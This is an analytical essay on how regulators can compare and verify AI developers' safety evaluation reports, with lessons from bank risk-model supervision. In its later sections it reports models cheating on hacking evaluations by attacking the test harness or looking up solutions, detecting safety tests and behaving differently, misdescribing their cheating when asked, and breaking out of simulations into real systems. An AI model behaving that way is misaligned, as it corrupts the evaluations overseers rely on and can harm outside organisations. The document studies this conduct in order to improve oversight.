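The format of a question can hide a real difference between models. OpenAI's report on o3, a model from April 2025, included a test on troubleshooting virology experiments. Each question had one correct choice, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran it in its recommended format, which requires the model to select every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that o3 then scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The single-answer format may have been too easy to show the difference.

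The rule for giving credit also affects whether scores are comparable. Artificial Analysis (2026) uses a test called GDP.pdf, which has 1,275 criteria for questions about 100 documents. A model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion for that task. Suppose a task has 13 criteria and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would pass the task only 0.9¹³, or about 25%, of the time. One developer could report this performance as 90% and another as 25%.

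Many developers use an AI model to grade long answers. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which such graders favoured answers from models in their own family. A developer that used its own model as the grader might therefore get a small undeserved advantage. The regulator could avoid this by choosing one grader for everyone and checking a sample of its grades against those of human experts.

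Even with identical scoring, small differences may be due to chance. If the questions are a random sample of those the tester could have asked, the standard error of a success rate p on n questions is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). For a model that answers about half of 33 questions correctly, this is about 8.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 17 points. If two such models take separate 33-question tests, the margin for the difference between their scores is about 24 points. With 400 questions each, it falls to about 7 points.

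Without error bars, a regulator could spend months investigating a ten-point gap between two models' scores that a different choice of questions would have removed. Testing both models on the same questions usually narrows the margin of error on the gap, because the tester can compare the models question by question. Repeated runs also help, since a model may answer the same question differently each time.

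Readers also need something to compare a score with, and human experts' scores are often the best choice. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six tests with those of earlier Gemini models only. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores. The model did better than the experts on three tests and about as well on the others. However, the experts had taken a harder version of one of the tests, so that comparison favoured the model.

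### Recording the remaining differences

Some differences will remain after these steps. For example, one developer may have left hacking material out of its training data, or a security rule may have kept it from using the common tools. The regulator should list these differences beside the scores, with an estimate of their effect if anyone has measured it. The regulator would need such estimates to use Shleifer's method of adjusting for differences between firms.

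The best way to measure an effect is to change one condition and run the test again. SecureBio did this with the question format, which is how outsiders know that the format mattered. Evaluation Cards, an online tool that Reuel and colleagues built to gather published test results, can help identify which condition to change. When two results for the same model differ by more than 5%, it flags them and lists which recorded settings were different. It doesn't allow for chance, so two extra correct answers on a 33-question test would be enough to trigger a flag.

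If nobody keeps this list, a later reader will see only two numbers. An investigator may then accuse a developer of hiding something its report explained.

### Two reporting templates

A shared template makes these steps much easier. STREAM, a standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. They cover the threat the test represents, how the testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, the results, a human or other baseline, and the developer's conclusions. McCaslin and colleagues drew on advice from 23 experts, some of them at AI companies, and think the standard would be fairly easy to extend to areas such as cybersecurity.

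Most criteria have a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit. A developer meets the minimum for test size, for example, by stating how many questions it used. If it used only part of a longer test, it gets full credit by also giving the original number and explaining how it chose the questions. When a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Another criterion covers whether the developer states what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong, which would be very useful to anyone who later contests it.

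The Model Report under the EU's Code covers much more than tests, but parts of it help with comparison. Developers have to explain how their scores compare with human results and how they vary across model versions and test settings. They must also describe the access and resources they gave their own and outside testers. Whenever they update the report, they have to list what changed and why.

Neither template requires developers to run the same tests. A regulator with two complete Model Reports would know much more about how the tests differed, but it still couldn't compare the scores directly. To do that, it would have to add a short list of common tests, with fixed settings, to the Code's existing requirements. The public would still see less than the regulator because, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains, developers have to publish only summaries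 of their Model Reports.

### How complete current documents are

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reports, which were among the most detailed of their time. No test in the Google report met more than 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it, even partially. The best test in Anthropic's report met 11 of 23, and the best in OpenAI's met 11 of 20. All three reports failed to meet seven of the criteria, including the one requiring full details of elicitation. The reports came out before STREAM, so the developers hadn't ignored an agreed standard. They have written many reports since, and some of the gaps may have closed.

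The developers could improve a lot by copying one another. Google gave error bars for the virology test but left out the human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human scores but left out error bars. Stelling and colleagues found the same pattern in safety policies. The twelve developers scored between 8% and 34% overall, with a median of 18%, but a developer that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would score 54%. These scores are for what the developers promised to do, and their actual tests may be better or worse.

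In a newer and much broader study, Reuel and colleagues had collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models by June 2026. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The maximum length of the model's answer was missing 95.6% of the time. For tests in which a model works through many steps with tools, the plan and the limits for the run were always missing. Where both the developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and test, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none.

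Most of these results come from general tests of ability, so they are only indirect evidence about safety reports, but they show how often results disagree. Only 1.8% of model and test combinations had results from more than one party. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported on exactly the same measure, and in 52% of those cases their results differed by more than 5%. GPT-5's reported scores on one mathematics test ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. For Llama 3.2, one of Meta's models, two organisations reported 20.9% and 61.8% on the same test of general knowledge and reasoning.

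A complete report can still describe a bad test. Reuel and colleagues note that their measure of completeness covers "adequacy not rigor", and McCaslin and colleagues express the same reservation about STREAM. A developer could fill in every field for a test that was much too easy or had little to do with the danger. The regulator still needs an expert to spot such problems, though a complete report gives the expert the information to do so.

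### The AI Safety Index

The most developed public comparison of AI companies' safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, divided into 37 indicators. They used published documents, news reports, outside test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area and then averaged the six area grades.

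Of the six areas, Risk Assessment relates most closely to safety reports because it covers tests for dangerous abilities, elicitation and outside testing.

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Risk Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F |
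| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

A developer's rank also depends on which claim is compared. Z.ai ranks above xAI overall but below it in Risk Assessment. The overall grade would mislead a regulator interested in the quality of testing, because five-sixths of it comes from matters such as governance, privacy and public policy.

Comparing editions also requires care. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, perhaps partly because the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one expert was new.

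The index mostly grades what companies publish about their practices. The institute can't verify their claims, so it has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also has trouble telling a company with poor practices from one that keeps good practices private. A developer could therefore earn a better grade for a detailed but false report than for an honest and brief one. Part of the Current Harms area is an exception, because it uses scores from outside organisations that ran the same tests on different companies' models.

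Despite this limitation, the index is useful to a regulator because it shows which developers leave out information that others provide. The regulator can then ask those developers for it. To find out whether the information is true, the regulator needs an anchor.

### Running the same test on every model

When one outside body runs the same test on every developer's model, most of the differences described above disappear. Artificial Analysis already does something like this for models on the market. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. The company then takes the questions the model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share on which it guessed instead of declining. It calls this share the hallucination rate. In November 2026 the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%. The October figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11%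 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Even these figures aren't fully comparable. Many models have an effort setting that controls how much work they do before they answer. The 59% and 50% rates are for maximum effort, but the 11% rate is for high effort. The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon therefore reflects both the models and their settings. It isn't obvious which way the setting would change the rate, because extra effort might help a model recognise that it doesn't know something, or might lead it to guess after a longer search.

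Testing every model at its top setting doesn't solve the problem, because each company decides what its top setting means. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks some of the leading models "at their top effort settings". In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra produced 27,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per task at maximum effort, while Claude Fable 5.1 produced 78,000. A tester could run each model at several settings and compare them at similar amounts of work or cost. A gap as large as the one between 59% and 4% would probably remain, but a smaller one might disappear.

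The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly instead of declining when it doesn't know the answer, so two models with the same rate can give different numbers of wrong answers. Suppose Model X answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 200 and declines 200. Model Y answers 200 correctly, guesses wrongly on 400 and declines 400. Both have a hallucination rate of 50%, but Model Y gives twice as many wrong answers. A regulator concerned about the total number of errors would need another figure.

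It is easier to compare two models from one company under the same setting. The rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. Before concluding that it rose again to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra, a reader should check that the test hadn't changed versions. Testers have good reasons to revise their questions, since developers may train on them, even by accident. They can preserve the comparison by running a few older models on the new version.

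### The evaluators' access and independence

Artificial Analysis can measure wrong guesses using the ordinary product, but testing whether a model can help make a weapon needs much deeper access. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers who sign the Code must give outside evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They don't need an outside evaluator if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

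An anchor would be unreliable if developers gave the laboratory unequal access. If one developer supplied a version of its model without safeguards and another supplied only its product, the laboratory would be running the same questions on two different kinds of system. It should insist on the same access from every developer or report the results separately. It also needs about the same amount of time with each model, because evaluators may find more abilities if they have a few extra weeks.

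The Code doesn't require developers to share an evaluator. Each developer chooses its own and explains the choice in its Model Report. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, acknowledges in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that few organisations can do this work well and that they design their studies differently, partly because technical standards are lacking. Results from different evaluators may therefore be independent but still hard to compare.

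An evaluator also has a reason to please a developer that pays it or controls its access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties and that standard contract terms prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also recommend a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and new ways of paying for audits. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies about their evaluators' financial, commercial and governance ties, but four of the nine companies in its latest index didn't return the survey.

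The Code gives evaluators some protection once a model is on the market. Developers must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless it counts as similarly safe or safer. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on security and disclosure, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These rules make it easier to publish an unwelcome result, but an evaluator that depends on developers for its next contract may still hesitate, so a public budget would help too.

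## Interpreting a discrepancy between reports

Suppose Firm A reports that its model completed 10% of a set of hacking exercises, while two rivals with models of similar general ability each report about 50%. The regulator has listed every known difference between the firms' models, tests and scoring rules, and none accounts for the gap. Firm A may have understated the risk, and the regulator has to estimate how likely that is before deciding how much time to spend on the firm.

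### Five explanations for a gap

Firm A's model may simply be worse at hacking. Two models of the same general ability can have very different weaknesses, and a developer may not know what in the training caused them.

The tests may also differ in ways the reports don't mention. One firm might have dropped a few broken exercises. Another might have counted a run as a success when the model found the answer online instead of breaking into the system.

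A third explanation is weaker elicitation, where the firm gets less out of its model in testing than its rivals get out of theirs. This counts as understatement only if the firm could reasonably have tested better. It can happen to a careful firm too, perhaps because its rivals discovered a useful technique a month after it finished testing.

Chance can also produce a gap. If two equally able models each attempt 40 exercises, luck could easily produce scores of 40% and 50%, but hardly ever 10% and 50%. The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of comparisons. If a regulator makes 20 independent comparisons and each has a 5% probability of looking unusual by luck, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

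The remaining explanation is understatement. More than one of the five explanations can be true at once. For example, Firm A's model might be somewhat weaker than its rivals' models, and Firm A might also have tested it badly. An innocent difference therefore clears a firm of understatement only if it is large enough to explain the whole gap.

### How far a gap should raise suspicion

A regulator can use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs when it sees a gap between reports. The inputs below are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often AI developers understate risk.

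Suppose the regulator thinks that 10% of safety reports understate the risk. A gap like Firm A's appears in 60% of reports that understate the risk and 15% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 reports, 100 would understate the risk, and 60 of those would show such a gap. Of the other 900, 135 would show one. The probability that a report with such a gap understates the risk is therefore 60 ÷ (60 + 135), or about 31%.

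So the gap has tripled the regulator's estimate of the chance that Firm A is guilty. But because more than two-thirds of firms in Firm A's position would still be innocent, the gap is a good reason to question Firm A and a very poor basis for a penalty.

Suppose an independent laboratory repeats the exercises, using methods that a competent firm could have used when Firm A ran its test. The laboratory's result contradicts Firm A's report with probability 0.8 if Firm A understated and 0.05 if it did not. The retest therefore contradicts 48 of the 60 understated reports with a gap and about 7 of the 135 others. After a contradiction, the probability that Firm A understated is about 88%.

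If the retest supports Firm A, the probability falls to about 9%, slightly below where it started. A contradiction can move the regulator's opinion much further than the gap did because it is 16 times as likely for a firm that understated as for one that didn't, while the gap was only four times as likely.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If only 2% of reports were understated, the same gap would give a probability of 8%, and the contradictory retest would raise it to 57%. If the starting figure were 30%, the probabilities would be 63% and 96%. Two officials who disagree about how honest the industry is can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same gap, though a good retest brings their conclusions closer together.

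The retest also has to be fair to an honest firm. If the laboratory used software that its staff had designed for the rivals' models, it might contradict an honest Firm A 30% of the time instead of 5%. The probability of understatement after a contradiction would then be 54%, and the contradiction would be much weaker evidence than the regulator thought.

### Why agreement can be weak evidence

If five developers all report that their models are poor at hacking, how much this should reassure a regulator depends on whether their tests share the same errors. Suppose a test misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time. Five tests with independent errors would all miss it only about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵). If all five developers used the same test and it always failed in the same way, they would all miss the ability 20% of the time, as often as a single developer would.

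Real cases fall between these extremes. Let n be the number of reports and r the average correlation between their errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. If the errors have the same variance, σ², the variance of their average is σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. An average of independent reports would have a variance of σ² divided by the number of reports. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of comparators:

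n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five reports with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5, independent reports. Doubling the number of reports to ten raises this only to about 1.6, and no number could raise it above 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 helps far more, because the original five reports would then count as about 2.8.

The formula also applies when several developers disagree with one. If four rivals contradict Firm A but all used the same flawed software, their reports count as only about 1.4 independent reports, and Firm A may be the only one that measured correctly. If Firm A also used the software, the flaw cancels out when the results are compared, like any other common factor, and doesn't explain the gap.

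The correlation r concerns errors in the reports, and a regulator can see an error only where it has an anchor. It can't estimate r from how closely the reports agree, since reports on similar models should be similar anyway. It could retest a few models from different developers and check whether the reports were wrong in the same direction, though with so few developers the estimate would be rough.

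Developers can make the same mistake because they use the same public tests, hire from one another and may rely on the same few outside evaluators. Some models also recognise tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found that several Chinese models could do this and changed their behaviour. One of them, Kimi K2.6, scored 60% on the laboratory's measure of this awareness. If several developers' models behave well only during tests, all of their reports will be too reassuring, even if every developer is honest.

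### Banks that lend to the same borrower

Banking offers some of the best evidence on how firms report their own risks. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Under international rules introduced in the 2000s, a large bank can use its own models to estimate the probability that each borrower will default. A lower estimate lets it hold less capital, so it has a motive to understate the risk. Several banks often lend to the same company, so researchers can compare their estimates for that company.

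Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, did this for large American loans that groups of banks had made together. They found that banks with less capital reported lower risks. Their 2014 working paper, *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, covers fifteen banks' reports on 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan in each quarter, they measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median estimate.

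One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it. When a bank's ratio of capital to risk-weighted loans was one percentage point lower, the probability of default it estimated was on average 0.07 points lower. Across whole portfolios, banks with little capital and banks with plenty differed by as much as one percentage point. For a typical loan, that could change the required capital by about a third.

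Plosser and Santos then tested other explanations, much as a safety regulator would have to. A bold bank might both hold little capital and take an optimistic view of its borrowers. But the same bank's estimates still fell over time as its capital fell. A selective bank might join only loans it considered unusually safe. Plosser and Santos found the same pattern when they allowed for how selective each bank was, and when they looked separately at the banks that arranged the loans, which had less choice about taking part.

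Incompetence was also a poor explanation, because it should cause errors in both directions. The link with capital was strongest for large loans, risky loans and loans to private companies. A low estimate saves more capital on a large loan, and outsiders have more trouble disputing estimates for private companies because they know less about them. No single result proves that banks understated risk on purpose, but together the results make the innocent explanations much less convincing.

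Plosser and Santos acknowledge an important limit of their study. They compared each bank's estimates with other banks' estimates, not with what happened to the borrowers. On average, only 2.4 banks reported an estimate for each loan. When only two banks report, the median is halfway between their estimates, so both appear equally far off and the comparison can't show which is wrong.

### Estimates that affect what a firm must do

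A study of German banks had the independent measurement that the American study lacked. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) found that banks systematically underreported risk and did so more when they had more to gain. The figures below come from the 2015 working paper, which compared the banks' estimates with actual defaults.

Of 1,603 German banks, 45 chose to use their own models to set their capital. The supervisor had to approve the models for one group of loans at a time, so the banks couldn't switch all their loans at once. They still estimated the probability of default for the loans they hadn't switched yet, but those estimates didn't affect their capital. Two banks that lent to the same company might therefore both estimate the probability that it would default in the next year, while only one of them used its estimate to set its capital.

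Estimates of the default rate were 22% to 45% lower when they counted than when they didn't. They were also less accurate, falling short of the actual default rate by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points more than the estimates that didn't count. This difference was large, since the companies in the study defaulted at a rate of only about 2% to 3% a year.

Behn and colleagues considered whether the banks had just been overcautious about the loans still awaiting approval. The estimates for those loans matched actual defaults fairly well, and an overcautious model would have delayed the approval that the banks wanted. The banks also underestimated defaults most for companies with low estimates, where understatement lowered the capital requirement most. Cutting an estimate from 1% to 0.5% reduced the share of the loan that counted towards the requirement by about 30 percentage points, while cutting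 it from 3% to 2.5% reduced that share by only 8.

Banks charged higher interest rates on the loans for which they reported lower risk, even when the borrower was the same. Behn and colleagues had interest rates for only a small part of their sample, but the result suggests that the banks knew these loans were risky.

A safety regulator could also look for similar contradictions within a single developer, which wouldn't require another developer's report. If Firm A tells the regulator that its model is poor at hacking but advertises it to security companies as an expert at finding software flaws, at least one of those claims is wrong. The regulator could also compare tests that affect a release with tests that the company's researchers ran for their own purposes. Consistently lower scores on the tests that affect a release would be suspicious.

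### What banking supervisors do about outliers

European Union law requires supervisors to investigate banks whose results differ significantly from most of their peers. If a bank's method understates the capital it needs, and differences in risk don't explain this, the supervisor must take corrective action. The European Banking Authority (EBA) helps by collecting the banks' estimates every year and publishing benchmarks.

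For the 2025 exercise, EBA (2026) gathered supervisors' answers on 87 banks. On average, the supervisors considered almost half of the estimates adequate. In several types of lending, they judged about 10% to 13% of the estimates too low without justification. They rarely judged more than 5% too high without justification. Unmotivated mistakes should be split more evenly between too low and too high, so this imbalance fits the two academic studies. A safety regulator can't infer from it how often developers understate risk, but it makes a starting figure of 10% look less arbitrary.

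In 49% of the answers, supervisors said they had not used the comparison to identify new cases of possible underestimation. The EBA explains that in many cases they already knew about the problem and were dealing with it. By then they had spent years inspecting the banks' models.

Regulators responded mainly by making the banks' methods more alike. In 2016 the EBA began a repair programme, with common rules on what counts as a default and how to estimate its probability. The European Central Bank also conducted a large review of the models. Banks were supposed to finish most of the changes by January 2022, but supervisors expected some to take until 2026 because each revised model has to be developed, checked and approved.

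Estimates have since become more similar for several kinds of lending. For loans to companies, the range that contains all but the most extreme banks narrowed from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025, while the range for the middle half hardly changed. The EBA thinks the regulators' work may have caused this.

However, a narrower range of estimates isn't necessarily more accurate. Plosser and Santos warn that formal comparisons may lead a bank to report what it thinks other banks believe rather than what it believes itself. Banks that copied each other's estimates would look more consistent, but the supervisor would have fewer independent opinions. In the formula above, r would rise and the effective number of comparators would fall.

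The EBA also checked whether banks with more defaults over the past ten years reported higher probabilities of default. On average they did, but banks with similar records still gave widely different estimates. The EBA plans to spend the next few years finding out why. These differences remain even though the banks have long records of defaults and supervisors have been comparing the banks for more than a decade, so a safety regulator should expect to leave some gaps between developers unexplained.

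### A fault that all the models shared

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which shows the weakness of ranking. AISI reported that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models had to hack into a simulated computer system, within set rules, to find a hidden sequence of characters. AISI counted it as cheating if a model tried to reach the goal by breaking those rules or going outside the task. Some models searched the internet for the solution, and others attacked the system that was running the test.

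AISI used another AI model to look for cheating in records of the tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates for 475 runs of each model.

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

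Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat in about 37 of its 475 runs, or about 8%. A regulator that judged each model against the others would still rate it well, because the average is 11%. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates in the table, but it could easily explain the order of the three OpenAI models. Every figure is a minimum, because the monitoring model could miss cases.

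A model's cheating can also make honest reports differ. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 exercises properly and gets the right answer to another 10 by cheating. A developer that checks only the final answers reports 50%, while one that reads the records and rejects the cheated answers reports 40%. The more careful developer then appears to have understated its model's ability. For this reason, AISI reads the records of its own published tests by hand. It says that cheating significantly affected another organisation's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

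Developers could all miss cheating in the same way. When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, their answers described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. If every developer checked for cheating by asking the model, all of their reports would be wrong and comparing them would reveal no discrepancy. AISI found the cheating by running one test on models from two developers and examining what each model did.

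### One disclosure followed by others

Ranking can also penalise the first company to admit a problem. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet.

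On 30 July, someone comparing published reports might have concluded that Anthropic's testing was unusually careless. Meta then confirmed that one of its models had also entered a real company's systems (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026), and Google confirmed a similar problem (Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

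AISI, the independent tester, had the same trouble. It had given models internet access and turned off the developers' filters to see what a capable attacker might do with them. On 28 July its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's finding that AI agents took unauthorised action on the live internet 19 times in 122 runs of two exercises. These attempts on real organisations failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

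The sequence shows that a regulator learns little from a developer's silence. Suppose half of all developers have had such an incident, and only a quarter of those have disclosed it. Among eight developers, four would have had an incident and one of those four would have disclosed it. Three of the seven silent developers would therefore have had an incident, so silence would lower the regulator's estimate of the chance that a developer had one only from 50% to 43%.

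A regulator should therefore treat the first disclosure as a clue about the whole industry. It can ask every developer, and should ask its own laboratory, whether test systems have internet access, what monitoring would detect an escape and whether anyone has searched the old records.

### Checking a report against a company's internal evidence

Comparing developers' public reports won't reveal discrepancies between a report and the evidence inside the company that wrote it. The American research organisation METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports using non-public information.

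METR (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's February risk report, about the danger from models that automate AI research. The section relied heavily on unpublished material, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress and a survey about how people in the company used the model. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the survey evidence was weak. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says where unpublished material affected its judgement. METR also expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so the review may have led to a correction without any finding of bad faith.

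In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend.) METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

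Anthropic may have reached the right conclusion using evidence that would not have shown whether it was wrong. A regulator that checked only whether the conclusion was correct would have missed this. As models become more capable, the reason METR found convincing will stop applying, and the weak monitoring will matter more.

METR followed this in November with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. In a separate review the same month, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The August report described the situation in July, so some of the difference may come from the later date of METR's assessment. Readers can't easily judge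 how much, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

These reviews could make Anthropic look worse than a developer that has never allowed one. An inspector who sees more internal evidence will usually find more faults, so the number of known faults depends partly on how much a company has let others see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) reduced this problem by assessing Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the same pilot, though any mistake in METR's approach could affect all four assessments.

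### Query, retest, inspect

A regulator should normally begin by asking Firm A about the gap, since this is the easiest step that could explain it. Before asking, it should tell the firm to keep the tested version of the model and all the test records, because either could soon be lost. It can then request the exact settings, the number of runs, the reasons for excluding any runs, and a random sample of the results. A general assurance that the test was sound is weak evidence, since a firm that had understated its results would give the same assurance.

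The rivals should receive the same questions, since they may have reported scores that are too high, perhaps by counting runs in which the model cheated. Asking every firm also avoids revealing to the industry which one is under suspicion.

In the numerical example, 195 of 1,000 reports showed a gap, and 135 of those came from firms that had not understated. Suppose that 45 of the 135 gaps came from differences between the tests, and that the regulator can identify all 45 from the firms' answers. Dropping those cases leaves 150 reports, 60 of them understated. The probability of understatement among the remaining firms rises from 31% to 40% because differences between the tests have been ruled out as an explanation for their gaps.

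The laboratory should next repeat Firm A's test exactly as Firm A described it, then run it again with the effort that a competent firm could reasonably have made at the time. Comparing the two results helps to distinguish a false figure from a weak test.

| Firm A's stated settings | Reasonable effort | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | About 10% | Firm A's model is weaker, or the rivals' scores are too high |
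| About 10% | About 50% | Firm A's figure is accurate, but its test was too weak |
| About 50% | About 50% | Firm A's figure is wrong, or it tested another version |

The laboratory should retest at least one rival's model in the same way to find out which explanation in the first row is right. It also has to read the records of its own runs, since the models may cheat there too.

With the same probabilities as before, the retest would contradict 48 of the 60 understated reports and four or five of the other 90. The regulator would then have about 52 firms to inspect instead of 195, and more than nine in ten of them would have understated the risk.

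An inspection is the slowest and most intrusive step, but the regulator needs it to learn what a retest can't show. Inspectors can look for runs that the firm left out, compare drafts of the report and ask the engineers why they stopped testing when they did. Suppose they find that a week before the firm reported that the model solved a tenth of the exercises, an engineer wrote in a message that it had solved half with better tools. The message would be evidence that the firm knew the model could do better than it reported. If they find instead that the staff ran out of time and said so in an early draft, that would suggest a weak test and a misleading omission.

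The order can change when waiting is dangerous. If Firm A plans to release its model next week and an error could cause serious harm, the regulator may have to start the retest on the day it sends the questions.

Even when everything works as in the example, these steps miss 52 of the 100 understated reports, because 40 never show a gap and 12 more pass the retest. Counting smaller gaps would catch some of the 40 but also raise many more false alarms. Random retests would find some of the others.

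## Attaching consequences to a firm's relative standing

So far, the regulator has used comparison only to decide which developers to question. It could also attach financial consequences or public embarrassment to how a developer ranks among its peers, but this would give developers a reason to make their figures look better. Pollitt says that electricity companies also compare costs privately among themselves. He considers these comparisons more accurate because the companies don't have to worry about what a regulator will do with the results.

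### Four kinds of consequence

Publishing a ranking is the cheapest option. Customers, insurers and investors can judge it for themselves, and the regulator doesn't have to defend a fine in court. *Has yardstick competition had its day?* (2005), by Oxera, an economics consultancy that advises utilities, mentions another benefit, which is that firms can see who is leading and learn from how the leader operates.

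A ranking doesn't show how far apart the firms are. Suppose a laboratory tests five developers' safeguards with 100 attacks each, and the safeguards stop 80, 78, 77, 75 and 40 attacks. The developer in fourth place is nearly as good as the first and far better than the fifth, but the ranking shows only that it came second to last. The order of the top four may also be due to luck, since each of their scores has a margin of error of about eight points. The regulator would do better to publish the scores with their margins of error, or to sort the developers into two or three bands.

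A second option is to reward the top-ranked developer or fine the bottom-ranked one. The regulator then needs to know only the ranking, which does not change when something affects all developers equally. But one developer is always fined, even if all of them were careful. If five equally careful developers are reviewed yearly and luck decides the ranking, each has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of being fined at least once in four years. If all five are careless, four still avoid a fine each year.

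The regulator could instead fine each developer for how far it falls below the average of its peers, which is closer to Shleifer's payment rule. At $1 million per point, the developer that stopped 40 attacks would pay $37.5 million. The other four would pay nothing, because its very low score reduces the average they have to meet. Even the developer that stopped 75 is more than six points above the average of its peers. Using the median of the peers would remove this protection, but the developer that stopped 75 would then owe $2.5 million for a gap that could easily be luck, so the regulator would have to ignore small gaps.

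Germany's electricity regulator is cautious about turning such distances into money, even though it has far more firms to compare. In its first exercise, in 2007, it started with 328 companies and kept 205 after removing outliers. As Pollitt describes, it scores each company in four ways, uses the most favourable result, and treats no company as less than 60% efficient. Under a proposal for 2029, that floor would rise to 70%. These rules presumably treat some inefficient companies too leniently, but a safety regulator with only a handful of developers to compare would have even more reason for caution.

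The mildest option is to let an unusual report trigger only an inspection, so that a mistaken comparison does little harm. Any penalty would then depend on what inspectors find at the developer, and should be easier to defend in court than one based on its rivals' figures. Comparison has a similarly limited role in British price reviews, which Pollitt describes as a kind of negotiation. The comparison helps the regulator form its opening position, and the company has to justify asking for more.

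A developer can avoid an inspection by reporting results close to its peers'. If it knows the regulator inspects any developer that reports a success rate more than 20 points below the average, it can run a weak test and stop once its rate is 19 points below. The regulator should keep the threshold private and vary it.

For safety reports, the regulator should probably start with inspection. If it later adds fines, it should limit them to large gaps in things an auditor can count.

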